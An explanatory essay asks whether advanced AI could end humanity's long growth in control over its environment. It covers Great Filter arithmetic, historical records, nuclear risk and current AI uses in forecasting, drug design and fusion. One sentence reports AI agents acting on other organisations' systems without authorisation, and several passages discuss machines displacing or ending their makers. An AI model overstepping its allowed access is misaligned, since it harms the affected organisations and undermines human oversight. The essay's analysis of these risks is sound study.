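# Whether advanced AI could end the long growth of human control over the environment

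## The two questions: losing control and failing to last

For most of history, new tools have let people control more of their surroundings. A farmer with an irrigation canal depends less on rain, and a family with a furnace can choose how warm the house is in winter. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work, might end that pattern, because it could come to make the decisions that people now make. Astronomers and philosophers have also asked whether AI could explain why nobody has seen a sign of life from another star. The idea is that every technical species might build AI at about the same stage, and that almost none might last or spread afterwards.

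If AI systems killed everyone and then broke down, the answer to both questions would be yes, because human control would end and so would any prospect of settling other planets. But the answers can differ. Machines that displaced their makers might go on expanding without them, and a species could keep full control of its home planet but never leave it.

### Control and influence

Human control over the environment is people's ability to reliably bring about the conditions they intend in their surroundings, without giving up more than they are willing to. If rain happens to follow a ceremony, the people who held it still don't control the weather, and a town that can hold back its river only by going bankrupt has very little control over the river.

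Influence is broader than control because it includes any large effect on the surroundings, intended or not. It can grow while control shrinks. Nobody burned coal to warm the planet, yet the warming is among the largest effects humans have ever had. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, in an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, cited global warming as a case where growing power over nature has begun to limit human freedom. So greater human influence on the Earth is not by itself evidence of greater control.

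A reversal is a lasting fall in human control that a technology causes, whether or not humans die out. It would include a world where billions of people live comfortably but cannot change what machines do with the land and the power grid. An asteroid strike would not count, since no technology causes it, and neither would a collapse from which people recover.

### Albrecht and Žižek on the end of mastery

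In *On the Interrelation between Technology and Evolution*, Rudolf Albrecht (1988) assumed that evolution supplies human motives and argued that technology had served those motives well by letting people live in more places. He extrapolated the growth of technology and its associated knowledge, and concluded that both would exceed the human capacity to handle them efficiently and would become dissociated from humans. Ivliev (2026) gives a fuller account of the chapter in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. According to Ivliev, Albrecht treated technology as a continuation of evolution because people can store what they learn about their environment outside their genes. This store then outgrows what any individual can understand. Albrecht feared that as computers and AI became central to expansion into space, humans might become what Ivliev calls passengers in systems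 that they created.

Albrecht's argument is weakest where it moves from a lack of understanding to a loss of control. No individual fully understands an airliner, but people still control airliners through teams that each check a part. His conclusion requires systems that no group of humans can check, and in 1988 he could only extrapolate to that point. The step is more plausible for AI than for other machines, since an AI system could both produce the knowledge and act on it without a human team in between.

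Žižek's argument is about what engineers are trying to do. In a column in the Taipei Times (2023), he responded to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, which had asked for a six-month pause in AI development. He called AI a "dialectical reversal" of the attempt to dominate nature, in which researchers build opaque models partly to see what unplanned properties will emerge. He drew on the French philosopher and engineer Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who had written years earlier that the coming technology "aims precisely at nonmastery". Dupuy's engineer of tomorrow gives up control by choice, unlike the sorcerer's apprentice in the folk tale, who loses control of an enchanted broom through carelessness. A longer version of the article in Worldcrunch adds that, for Dupuy, this engineer will measure success by how much his creations surprise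 him rather than by how closely they match his original aims. Project Syndicate, which distributed the column, introduced it by saying that AI is about "relinquishing control altogether".

Dupuy's description fits AI models whose abilities developers discover only after training, but developers can be surprised by a model and still be able to correct it or switch it off. Similarly, chemists screen thousands of compounds hoping for surprises, and they can set aside a dangerous one. Žižek offers no evidence that AI developers are losing the ability to correct their models or switch them off, and the people who signed the letter evidently wanted more control.

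His argument is stronger when he asks whose control is at stake. He suspected that the AI companies wanted an agreement with governments to keep power where it already was, and he asked in what sense everyone else had been free before. Any definition that treats "people" as one party would still count it as human control if a few owners directed the AI systems and nobody else had a say, but that is human control only in a narrow sense.

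### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The question about other civilisations goes back to a lunch in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) defines the paradox as a conflict between the expectation that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere and the apparently lifeless universe we observe.

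The expectation comes from the large number of stars and the long time available. Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, counts about 100 billion stars in our galaxy and about 100 billion galaxies in the observable universe. An AI-controlled spacecraft that builds copies of itself wherever it lands could start a wave that reaches every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in about twenty million years at a hundredth. Some planets are billions of years older than the Earth. One expanding civilisation (biological or machine, spreading from star to star and changing what it occupies) would be enough, even if none of the others expanded.

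The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, turned the absence of such a civilisation into an inference about probabilities. He listed the steps on the way from dead matter to a civilisation that colonises the universe, and noted that the list was incomplete:

1. the right star system, including organic matter
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
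5. sexual reproduction
6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where humanity is now
9. a colonisation explosion

Biologists have a plausible story for each step up to the eighth, and technological optimists have one for the ninth. If all these stories were right, colonisers from elsewhere should have reached us by now. So at least one step must be far less likely than it looks, and Hanson called whatever makes it so the Great Filter. With about 10^22 stars in view and no colonisers, the chance of completing every step can hardly be much above 1 in 10^22 per star. Hanson showed how moderately unlikely steps could combine to give odds that low. Suppose there are nine hard steps in biology, plus two that a world passes or fails only once (getting a suitable planet, and not destroying itself soon after reaching our stage). Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) show in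 *The Great Filter* that a chance of 1 in 100 at each of the eleven gives 10^-22.

Hanson himself thought that most of the filter lay in biology. He argued that the biological steps could be very hard even though life on Earth got through them in reasonable time, and gave an example about locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, the fourth and fifth take about 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is ten times harder. A step that took 300 million years on Earth might therefore typically take 30 billion.

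*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the hard-steps model and treats the Great Filter as dependent on it. That seems too strong. Hanson's case for a filter in the past relies on hard steps, but his inference that some step must be improbable does not. If the biological steps turn out to be easy, more of the improbability has to lie ahead. Wilman and colleagues report that other critics see no paradox because the search has barely begun. This is a good point about radio signals but a weaker one about colonisation, which on Hanson's assumptions would have changed the solar system visibly long ago.

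### Early and late filters

If the filter is early, meaning it acts before a species reaches humanity's present stage, then humans are a very rare success, and the empty sky is not a bad sign for their future. If it is late, many civilisations have reached this stage and nearly all of them then failed. Bostrom sees no reason to think that humans will be luckier.

This is why he hoped Mars would turn out to be sterile. Life that had arisen there independently would show that the first steps are easy, which would rule out some candidates for an early filter and make a late one more probable. A vertebrate fossil would rule out many more early candidates. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) gives the general rule that life elsewhere is "worse news" the closer it is to our own stage of development.

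Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, checked whether the rule holds under a proper statistical treatment. They split the path into three chances: that a planet develops simple life, that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours, and that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. They then calculated how discovering life on one other planet would change the expected value of the last chance. The discovery lowered that value, as Bostrom had argued, when they assumed that the three chances were independent. It raised the value when they assumed that all three were equal, as they might be if a universe either favours complexity at every level or hinders it at every level. They found the assumption of equal chances a bit too extreme. Whether the discovery is bad news therefore depends on what one believes about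 the universe beforehand, and there is very little data to settle that.

A late filter also has to stop nearly every civilisation for good. Bostrom points out that a thousand-year dark age would not be enough, since a civilisation could fail this way a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would not be enough either, because some civilisations would be lucky and escape them. The most likely candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. His list of dangers includes a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms humans in practically every intellectual task) with destructive goals.

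### How strong a late filter has to be

Let n be the number of civilisations that have reached our stage, early enough for their expansion to be visible here, and let q be the chance that any one of them goes on to expand. Each fails with chance 1 − q. If their fates are independent, the chance that none passes is

(1 − q)^n

If n = 1,000,000, an even chance of silence requires (1 − q)^1,000,000 to equal one half, so q must be about 0.0000007, or 7 in 10 million. Even a danger that destroyed 99.9% of civilisations would leave about a thousand survivors, and the chance of a silent sky would be less than 1 in 10^400.

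Hanson considered it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster. If there were a million such worlds, the chance that none escaped would be about 37%, so silence would be fairly unsurprising. But this would explain only a small part of his filter, since reaching 1 in 10^22 takes another sixteen factors of ten.

The filter could be a series of crises rather than a single event. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) describes independent crises, each of which a society has about a one-half chance of surviving. Seventy of them would bring the odds of reaching the stars below 1 in 10^21. For the case of a million civilisations, twenty-one would be enough. The paper adds that real crises may not be independent, since many involve similar problems, such as scarcity. A society that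 had learned to handle one crisis might then do better at the next, which would weaken the filter.

The formula has a similar weakness, because civilisations might share a fate for some common reason. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows n. Silence roughly limits the product of n and q, which should not be much above 1. If a million civilisations have reached our stage, q has to be tiny. If humanity is the first, there have been no trials, so the empty sky is no evidence about its chances. We would expect a small n if there were an early filter.

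### Four combinations of control and expansion

Whether human control lasts and whether expansion from the home planet goes on are separate matters, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Expansion goes on | Expansion stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Human control lasts** | Neither reversal nor filter: people settle other worlds and still direct their machines | Filter only: people run their own planet as they wish and never settle others |
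| **Human control ends** | Reversal only: machines displace people and spread without them | Both: human control ends and nothing is left that expands |

For another species, "human control" means the control that the makers of the technology had. A late filter exists only if nearly all civilisations at our stage end up in the right-hand column, so one civilisation that stops expanding is not enough. The reversal cells assume that a technology ended control.

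Hanson acknowledged a possibility that belongs in the top right cell and is easy to overlook: travel between the stars might be effectively impossible. Humans would then have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system at any substantial speed. That would explain the silence without a disaster. A nuclear war that nobody survived belongs in the bottom right, as does the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that AI ends civilisations before they can establish themselves on more than one planet.

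Albrecht's passengers belong in the bottom left, because the expansion into space goes ahead but humans no longer have a say in it. Žižek's argument belongs in the bottom row but could fall in either column, because engineers who give up mastery could end up with machines that spread or machines that fail. Hanson treats machine intelligences as possible colonists alongside biological descendants, so in his view a civilisation whose machines took over and then filled the galaxy would have passed the filter.

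## The historical record: how far tools have extended human control

Nobody can measure human control over the environment as a whole, but several long-term records track parts of it: how much energy people take from their surroundings, how many children survive, how many people die in storms and droughts, and how much grain a field yields. All of these measures have improved greatly, mostly in the last two centuries.

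### Energy

The longest series is the work of the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris (2022), who argues in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* that people have been finding ways to capture more energy for at least 45,000 years. He counts everything they take from their environment: food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. A person needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day as food, and the rest can go into heating, building, transport and so on. These are some of his estimates for the most developed part of the West, which was Italy in Roman times and the United States in 2000:

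| Date | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 |
| 5000 BCE | 8,000 |
| 3000 BCE | 12,000 |
| 1300 BCE | 21,500 |
| 1000 BCE | 20,000 |
| 100 CE | 31,000 |
| 700 CE | 25,000 |
| 1500 CE | 27,000 |
| 1800 CE | 38,000 |
| 1900 CE | 92,000 |
| 2000 CE | 230,000 |

The figure took 9,000 years to double the first time, but it more than doubled in each of the last two centuries. Because the series follows the leading region, most people at most dates captured less than it shows.

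The early figures are partly guesswork. Morris estimates that north-west Europeans each captured 32,000 kilocalories a day in 1700, and thinks he is probably less than 10% out. A figure above 35,000 would leave too little growth to power the industry and transport of the next century, while one below 30,000 would make it hard to explain how trade and farming had expanded so much since 1400.

Rome is much harder to estimate. Wages in Rome and Pompeii would have bought wheat containing between 12,000 and more than 43,000 kilocalories a day, while estimates based on the empire's total output range from about 7,000 to 13,000 per working day. Morris sets his figure well above the output estimates because they leave out much of the firewood and other plant material that people used. That is a good reason to go higher, but his figure for the Roman peak could still be wrong by more than the entire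 decline that followed.

The geoscientist Earl Cook published similar estimates in 1971 without giving his sources, and Morris found that his own figures kept coming out close to Cook's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Morris used Cook's medieval figure to calculate his own for 1700.

Some scholars reject estimates of ancient prosperity. Morris quotes the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who called attempts to measure ancient incomes "a bit silly", and the economic historian Gregory Clark, who held that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BCE. Morris in effect concedes Clark's point about food, since skeletons suggest that diets and health were typically no better in Columbus's day than in 4000 BCE. But he thinks prosperity in manufactured goods roughly tripled over the same period, because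 houses improved so much.

Energy capture also measures influence more than control. A litre of petrol counts the same whether it takes someone to hospital or burns in a traffic jam. To see whether people were getting the results they wanted, it helps to look at outcomes nearly everyone wants.

### Children, disasters and harvests

Child mortality is probably the best single test, since almost all parents want their children to live. The psychologists Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) collected estimates for hunter-gatherer and historical populations and found that about a quarter of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. The United Nations estimates that about 9% of the world's children died before age five in 1990, and under 4% in 2022.

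The recent figures come from household surveys and registers of births and deaths. Sweden has had national registers since the mid-eighteenth century, but for most of the world before 1950 demographers work from parish books, skeletons and comparisons with later societies. Infant bones decay easily, so counts of skeletons tend to understate infant deaths. Even so, a fall from nearly half to a few per cent is far larger than any plausible error.

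On Morris's estimates, energy capture rose more than ninefold between 14,000 BCE and 1800, but there is little sign that children became much more likely to survive. People had gained a great deal of control over stone, metal, animals and plants without gaining much over infection. Child survival improved with clean water, vaccination, better food and the discovery that germs cause disease.

Deaths from natural disasters fell later. They averaged around half a million a year in the 1920s and 1930s and around 50,000 a year in the 2010s, according to EM-DAT, a database at the University of Louvain in Belgium. The world's population more than tripled in between, so the risk to an average person fell by well over 90%. A few enormous droughts and floods account for most of the early deaths, and which deaths count as drought deaths is partly a matter of definition, since war and government policy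 helped to cause many famines. But the database misses many small disasters from before about 1960, which makes the fall look smaller than it was.

People have learned to forecast cyclones, build shelters and move out of the way, though they have not learned to stop the storms. The cyclone that struck what is now Bangladesh in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people, while Cyclone Sidr killed a few thousand there in 2007. This is control in the sense that matters here, because people intended to survive and reliably did, although the weather was as violent as before.

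Crop yields measure control over a small piece of land. American farmers harvested about 1.6 tonnes of maize per hectare in the 1860s and much the same in the 1930s, and they now harvest about 11. Official statistics cover the whole period, so these figures are fairly reliable. Average cereal yields worldwide rose from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare in 1961 to about 4 in the early 2020s. Most of the gain came from new varieties, artificial fertiliser, irrigation and pesticides. Farmers today control their fields more closely than farmers did in 1860, but to keep the gain they need a steady supply of all four, so they rely far more on factories and pipelines elsewhere.

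Human control over the environment has therefore grown, but the growth began later and was less steady than the opening claim about "most of history" implies. Morris calls it "uneven and interrupted", and some of the interruptions lasted for centuries.

### Tasmania

The best-known case of people losing tools comes from Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that the Tasmanians had become too few to keep up their more difficult skills.

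The clearest evidence comes from bone tools and fish bones. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record by about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappear at around the same time. Later Tasmanians refused fish when Europeans offered it. However, one archaeologist has suggested that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

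In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most end up worse than the person they copy. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation then copies the best of those. A large group has more of these lucky learners, so its best member is more likely to make up for what the others lose. Under Henrich's assumptions, the average skill changes in each generation by

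−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people learning from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how widely the copies vary. Skill grows when the result is positive and decays when it is negative. The turning point is a critical number of learners, e^(α/β − 0.577).

Suppose β is 1 and a difficult craft has an α of 8. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by about 0.9 in each generation. With 800, which is Henrich's rough figure for the learners among some 4,000 Tasmanians, it falls by about 0.7. An easier craft with an α of 7 improves with either number of learners. The model can therefore explain why harder crafts decayed in Tasmania while stone tools became smaller and finer. Decline stops once people rely on tools that are easy enough for a small group to maintain.

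Henrich also considered whether the Tasmanians had chosen tools that suited a cold coast. He compared them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place and had bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticized both the evidence and the model. They accepted only the loss of bone points as certain. People made these points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians were still making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to produce. The researchers also argued that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best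 craftsman. Of eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex culture, six found that population size had no effect.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that learning from parents slows the process but does not change the critical number, provided that people sometimes copy the most skilled. They added that what matters is how many people share information, which the census counts used in the studies do not measure. Laboratory groups had also shown the predicted effect. But Henrich and colleagues left the dispute over the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper, so their reply does not answer the critics' argument about bone points. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, had already altered the model so that each learner could see only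 part of the population. Population size then made little difference under a wide range of conditions, and the size of each person's network and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more.

The Tasmanian loss was thus probably real but may have been much smaller than in the popular version of the story. Henrich wrote that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" the missing tools. The loss was also not a reversal in the sense used here, because the sea caused it, not a technology. The mechanism could still operate today. If machines took over a craft and few people kept learning it, N would fall for that craft, however large the population.

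### When complex societies collapse

Large populations can lose control too. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), argued that societies deal with problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, canals and specialists. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain itself that it has nothing in reserve for a bad harvest or an invasion, and some of its members do better by breaking away.

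Rome was one of his main examples. Conquest paid for itself while there were rich neighbours to plunder. Once those ran out, the empire had to pay for its garrisons and administrators out of each year's harvest, and emperors covered the gap by raising taxes and putting less silver in the coins. Morris's estimates of energy capture fall by about a fifth between 100 and 700 CE. The West did not regain the Roman level until about 1700, although Morris thinks China under the Song dynasty reached it around 1100.

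Tainter's explanation is hard to test because nobody can measure what one more official was worth in the third century. He also pointed out that collapse can be good for some of the people who live through it, since a peasant who no longer pays Roman taxes may eat better. It seems clear that these collapses were regional. While Italy declined, people elsewhere kept and improved the skills that Europeans later took up again. A collapse today might leave no region unaffected, because most countries now depend on the same supply chains.

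### Antibiotics and the climate

Some tools have worked as intended but also changed the environment in ways their makers could not manage. Antibiotics are the clearest example. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves the few resistant ones, which then multiply and can pass their resistance genes to other bacteria. Even proper use does this to some extent. Doctors began using methicillin against penicillin-resistant infections around 1960, and British researchers reported bacteria resistant to it in 1961. A large international study in *The Lancet* (2022) estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

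People still control bacterial infection far better than they did in 1930, so antibiotic resistance has undone only part of the gain. But it shows that control can decline even when people forget nothing and the drugs stay the same. To keep what they have gained, people must find new drugs at least as fast as bacteria adapt to the old ones.

Climate change has a different mechanism. Morris estimates that fossil fuels supplied about 7,000 of the 38,000 kilocalories a day that people in the leading Western economies captured in 1800, and about 41,000 of the 92,000 in 1900. The same fuels have helped to raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air from about 280 parts per million to more than 420, and the planet has warmed by more than 1 °C. Scientists understand the cause of this warming and engineers know many ways to reduce emissions, but people have very little control over it because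 no country can set the temperature alone, and each gets the benefit of the fuel it burns while sharing the damage with everyone else.

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) doubts that climate change could be the filter, because it is slow enough for people to respond. Speed does matter, and disaster deaths have fallen while the planet has warmed. But people may still fail to respond in time, and Bailey admits that this is an open question.

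### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were the first tool that many people thought could end the growth of human control. Most of the predicted deaths in a nuclear war come from hunger, not the explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail across much of the world. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled these effects and estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion.

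These figures depend heavily on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter, because most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Other researchers replied that the simulation had assumed too little fuel for the fires. The number of deaths also depends on what survivors do, such as whether countries keep trading food and whether people eat the grain they now feed to animals.

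Such a war has come close several times. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew's accounts differ, but according to some, the captain wanted to fire it and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight on clouds. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alert that reached President Yeltsin. In the first two cases, a great deal seems to have depended on one person's judgement, although the fact that nobody launched anything can also be read as evidence that the safeguards work. If governments gave AI systems a part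 in such decisions, they would add another way for a war to start.

Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. Extinction would require every group to die, including those in places such as New Zealand, which would cool less than the northern continents and normally produces far more food than it needs. If a war and its aftermath killed 99.9% of humanity, 8 million people would remain, probably about as many as were alive when farming began. They would have books, tools and metal that earlier people lacked. But they might live in small, isolated groups, and if Henrich is right about such groups, they could lose difficult skills before they had a chance to use the books.

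A nuclear war from which the survivors never recovered would therefore be a reversal. It would be part of a late filter only if nearly every other civilisation met a similar end.

Bailey gives three more reasons for considering nuclear weapons an unlikely filter: humanity has already survived them, states fear retaliation, and the weapons are hard to make. The difficulty of making them is a strong reason, though it may not apply to engineered pathogens, which need far less equipment. Humanity's survival so far is a weaker reason. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1945, there would still have been about a 45% chance of avoiding one for eighty years. A 5% annual chance looks much less likely, since the chance of avoiding a nuclear war for that long would have been less than 2%.

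### What survivors can infer

There is a further problem with arguing from survival. Nobody could ever look back on a catastrophe that had killed everyone, so a record that survivors have compiled might make the world seem safer than it is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, expressed this with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let C be a catastrophe in the past, E our existence today and Q the chance of surviving C. If C did not happen, our existence is taken as certain. Then

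P(C|E) = Q·P(C) / (Q·P(C) + 1 − P(C))

They imagined a huge volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and a 10% chance that humans survive it. Among 1,000 worlds like ours, the eruption happens on 500, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 worlds that had no eruption. So 550 worlds have people on them, and only 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

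The gap grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If Q is zero, no survivor ever finds such an event in the past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that would certainly cause extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had similarly argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare. To avoid this bias, they used the date when the Earth formed. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. From this they calculated that planet-destroying events from outside the Earth happen less than once in a billion years.

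The arithmetic behind the 5.5 is correct, but the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it does not support the conclusion. Someone who knew that the true chance was 50% should expect to find eruptions in only about 9% of past periods, but it doesn't follow that finding this rate should make someone suspect a 50% chance. If the danger were that great, people would almost certainly not have survived long enough to compile a long record. Their survival is therefore evidence that the danger is low, and Thomas shows that this evidence exactly offsets the effect of catastrophes missing from the record.

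His argument is easy to check in a small case. Suppose that people look back over n periods and find k eruptions, none of them fatal. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period, the probability of that history is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × Q^k

The last factor, the chance of surviving all k eruptions, does not contain p, so it does not affect which value of p fits the record best. That value is k/n. With one eruption in eleven periods, a true chance of 1 in 11 fits about seventy times better than a true chance of 1 in 2, however deadly the eruptions are.

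Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would have existed whatever happened there. The Martian can treat the Earth's record as ordinary evidence, like a series of coin tosses. Thomas argues that a human who knows the same facts should reach the same estimate, because knowing whether one is the human or the Martian gives no further information about volcanoes. The opposing view is that we should take our existence as given before we look at any evidence, in which case survival is not evidence of safety. Thomas rejects this partly because it could make ordinary reasoning about chance depend on how many people an event allows to exist. He expects this step to be controversial, but it seems more reasonable than the alternative, under which people could learn nothing from having survived.

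On Thomas's account, survivorship weakens the track record as evidence much less than the factor of 5.5 suggests. For most tools, it does not weaken it at all on either view. The plough and the steam engine could not have killed everyone, so Q was practically 1 and the formula gives back P(C) unchanged. Nuclear war is closer to that case than one might expect. If humanity had a 95% chance of surviving a nuclear war, a true 50% chance of war would appear to survivors as about 49%. A lack of survivors to notice a nuclear war therefore cannot explain why there has been none since 1945.

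The larger weakness is that past tools differ from the next one. The volcano model assumes that the danger stays the same from one period to the next, so that more periods give better evidence. That assumption doesn't hold for inventions, and a thousand harmless ones are weak evidence about the first that could be fatal. Nuclear weapons are the only widely accepted example of a tool that comes close to being fatal, and they have been in use for about eighty years. Thomas himself says there is little evidence to go on when a catastrophe would come from a new technology.

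The historical record is better evidence about reversals that people survive than about extinction, because survivors could have described them. Technology has never caused a lasting fall in humanity's overall control over the environment, and survivorship bias cannot explain the absence of such a fall. But in all the earlier cases, people decided what the tools were for, even when they could not control the effects. Bacteria are the nearest precedent for something that adapts to human attempts to control it, but they cannot plan.

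## AI in use today: more control over nature, less certain control over the tool

People now use AI to forecast the weather, search for antibiotics and steer fusion experiments. In these uses, as with earlier tools, people choose the goal and use the tool to reach it. Some AI models, called agents, carry out a task over many steps by running software and using websites. But in 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had acted on other organisations' systems in ways nobody had authorised.

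### Weather forecasts

On 25 February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and cooperating states, began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) every day alongside its physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS did better than the physics-based system on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth as much energy per forecast. The largest gain was 20%.

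The physics-based system uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AIFS has learned from past weather records how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. Both start from the same estimate of current conditions, which combines an earlier short forecast with around 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, boats and ground stations. AIFS therefore still depends on the older system for its starting point.

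A system that learns only from weather records can produce impossible forecasts, such as negative rainfall. ECMWF added limits that keep the output physically consistent, which substantially improved the rain and snow forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Later in 2025, ECMWF introduced a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts at once to show the range of possible outcomes. This version also beat its physics-based counterpart on many measures, but it uses a coarser grid (31 km against 9 km), and ECMWF says the physics-based version "remains indispensable" for fine detail.

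*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) extends the method to the sea and checks the wave forecasts against buoy and satellite measurements. The AI's forecasts of wave height several days ahead had about 10% less error than those of ECMWF's operational wave system. This would add roughly a day of warning, since a five-day forecast would be about as good as a four-day forecast used to be.

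As with cyclone warnings, a better forecast gives people more control over how the weather affects them only if someone can act on it. A ship's captain with an extra day's notice of high waves can take another route, but a harbour town cannot avoid the storm. Forecasting is also an unusually safe job to give an AI system. AIFS only produces numbers, and meteorologists find out within days whether they were right.

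### Antibiotics and fusion

Designing a drug comes closer to control, since a drug changes what happens in the body. Aarti Krishnan, Melis Anahtar and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *Cell* that they had used AI to design antibiotics from scratch. For gonorrhoea, they chose a small chemical fragment that their models predicted would kill the bacterium, and generated about 7 million molecules containing it. Filters for predicted strength, toxicity and novelty left about 1,000, and the researchers picked 80 of them. Chemists managed to make only two of the 80, and one worked.

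For MRSA, a bacterium that resists methicillin and many related drugs, the AI generated about 29 million molecules without a starting fragment. The researchers made and tested 22 of them, and six were strongly active against the bacterium. The best compound for each infection also reduced that infection in mice.

The team had not yet tested either compound in people. Drugs at this stage still face safety studies and several rounds of human trials, which usually take years and which most candidates fail. AI made the search much faster, but synthesis was already limiting the work, since chemists could make only 2 of the 80 gonorrhoea candidates. These later stages will limit how far faster discovery helps against antibiotic resistance.

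In fusion research, AI already helps control a physical process, though only in experiments. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot gas, called plasma, in a magnetic field. Shutting it down is risky because the plasma can become unstable as the current falls and release its energy onto the walls. Allen Wang and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) trained a model of these shutdowns on 311 runs of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. Only five of the runs were in the high-performance range that matters for a power plant. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find shutdown plans that avoided instability in simulation. These plans brought statistically significant improvements on the real machine. The model also worked on a run at 20% more current than the baseline, which is encouraging but only a small step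 beyond its training data.

Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nature* on an earlier experiment in which an AI adjusted DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, while it held hot plasma. They found that the controller could predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and change the heating and the plasma's shape to avoid it. No human operator could do this in time. People control such a plasma by setting the controller's goal and limits beforehand and checking afterwards whether it kept to them.

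AI has so far extended human control over the environment modestly, with good prospects of more. Only the weather forecasts are used in a daily public service, and they predict the weather without changing it. The results in which AI helps people act on nature come from studies in mice and from research reactors.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this gradual pattern will continue. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, and they expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive. The term does not imply that those effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

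Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide technological change into invention, which produces new methods; innovation, which turns methods into products; and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to use the products. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

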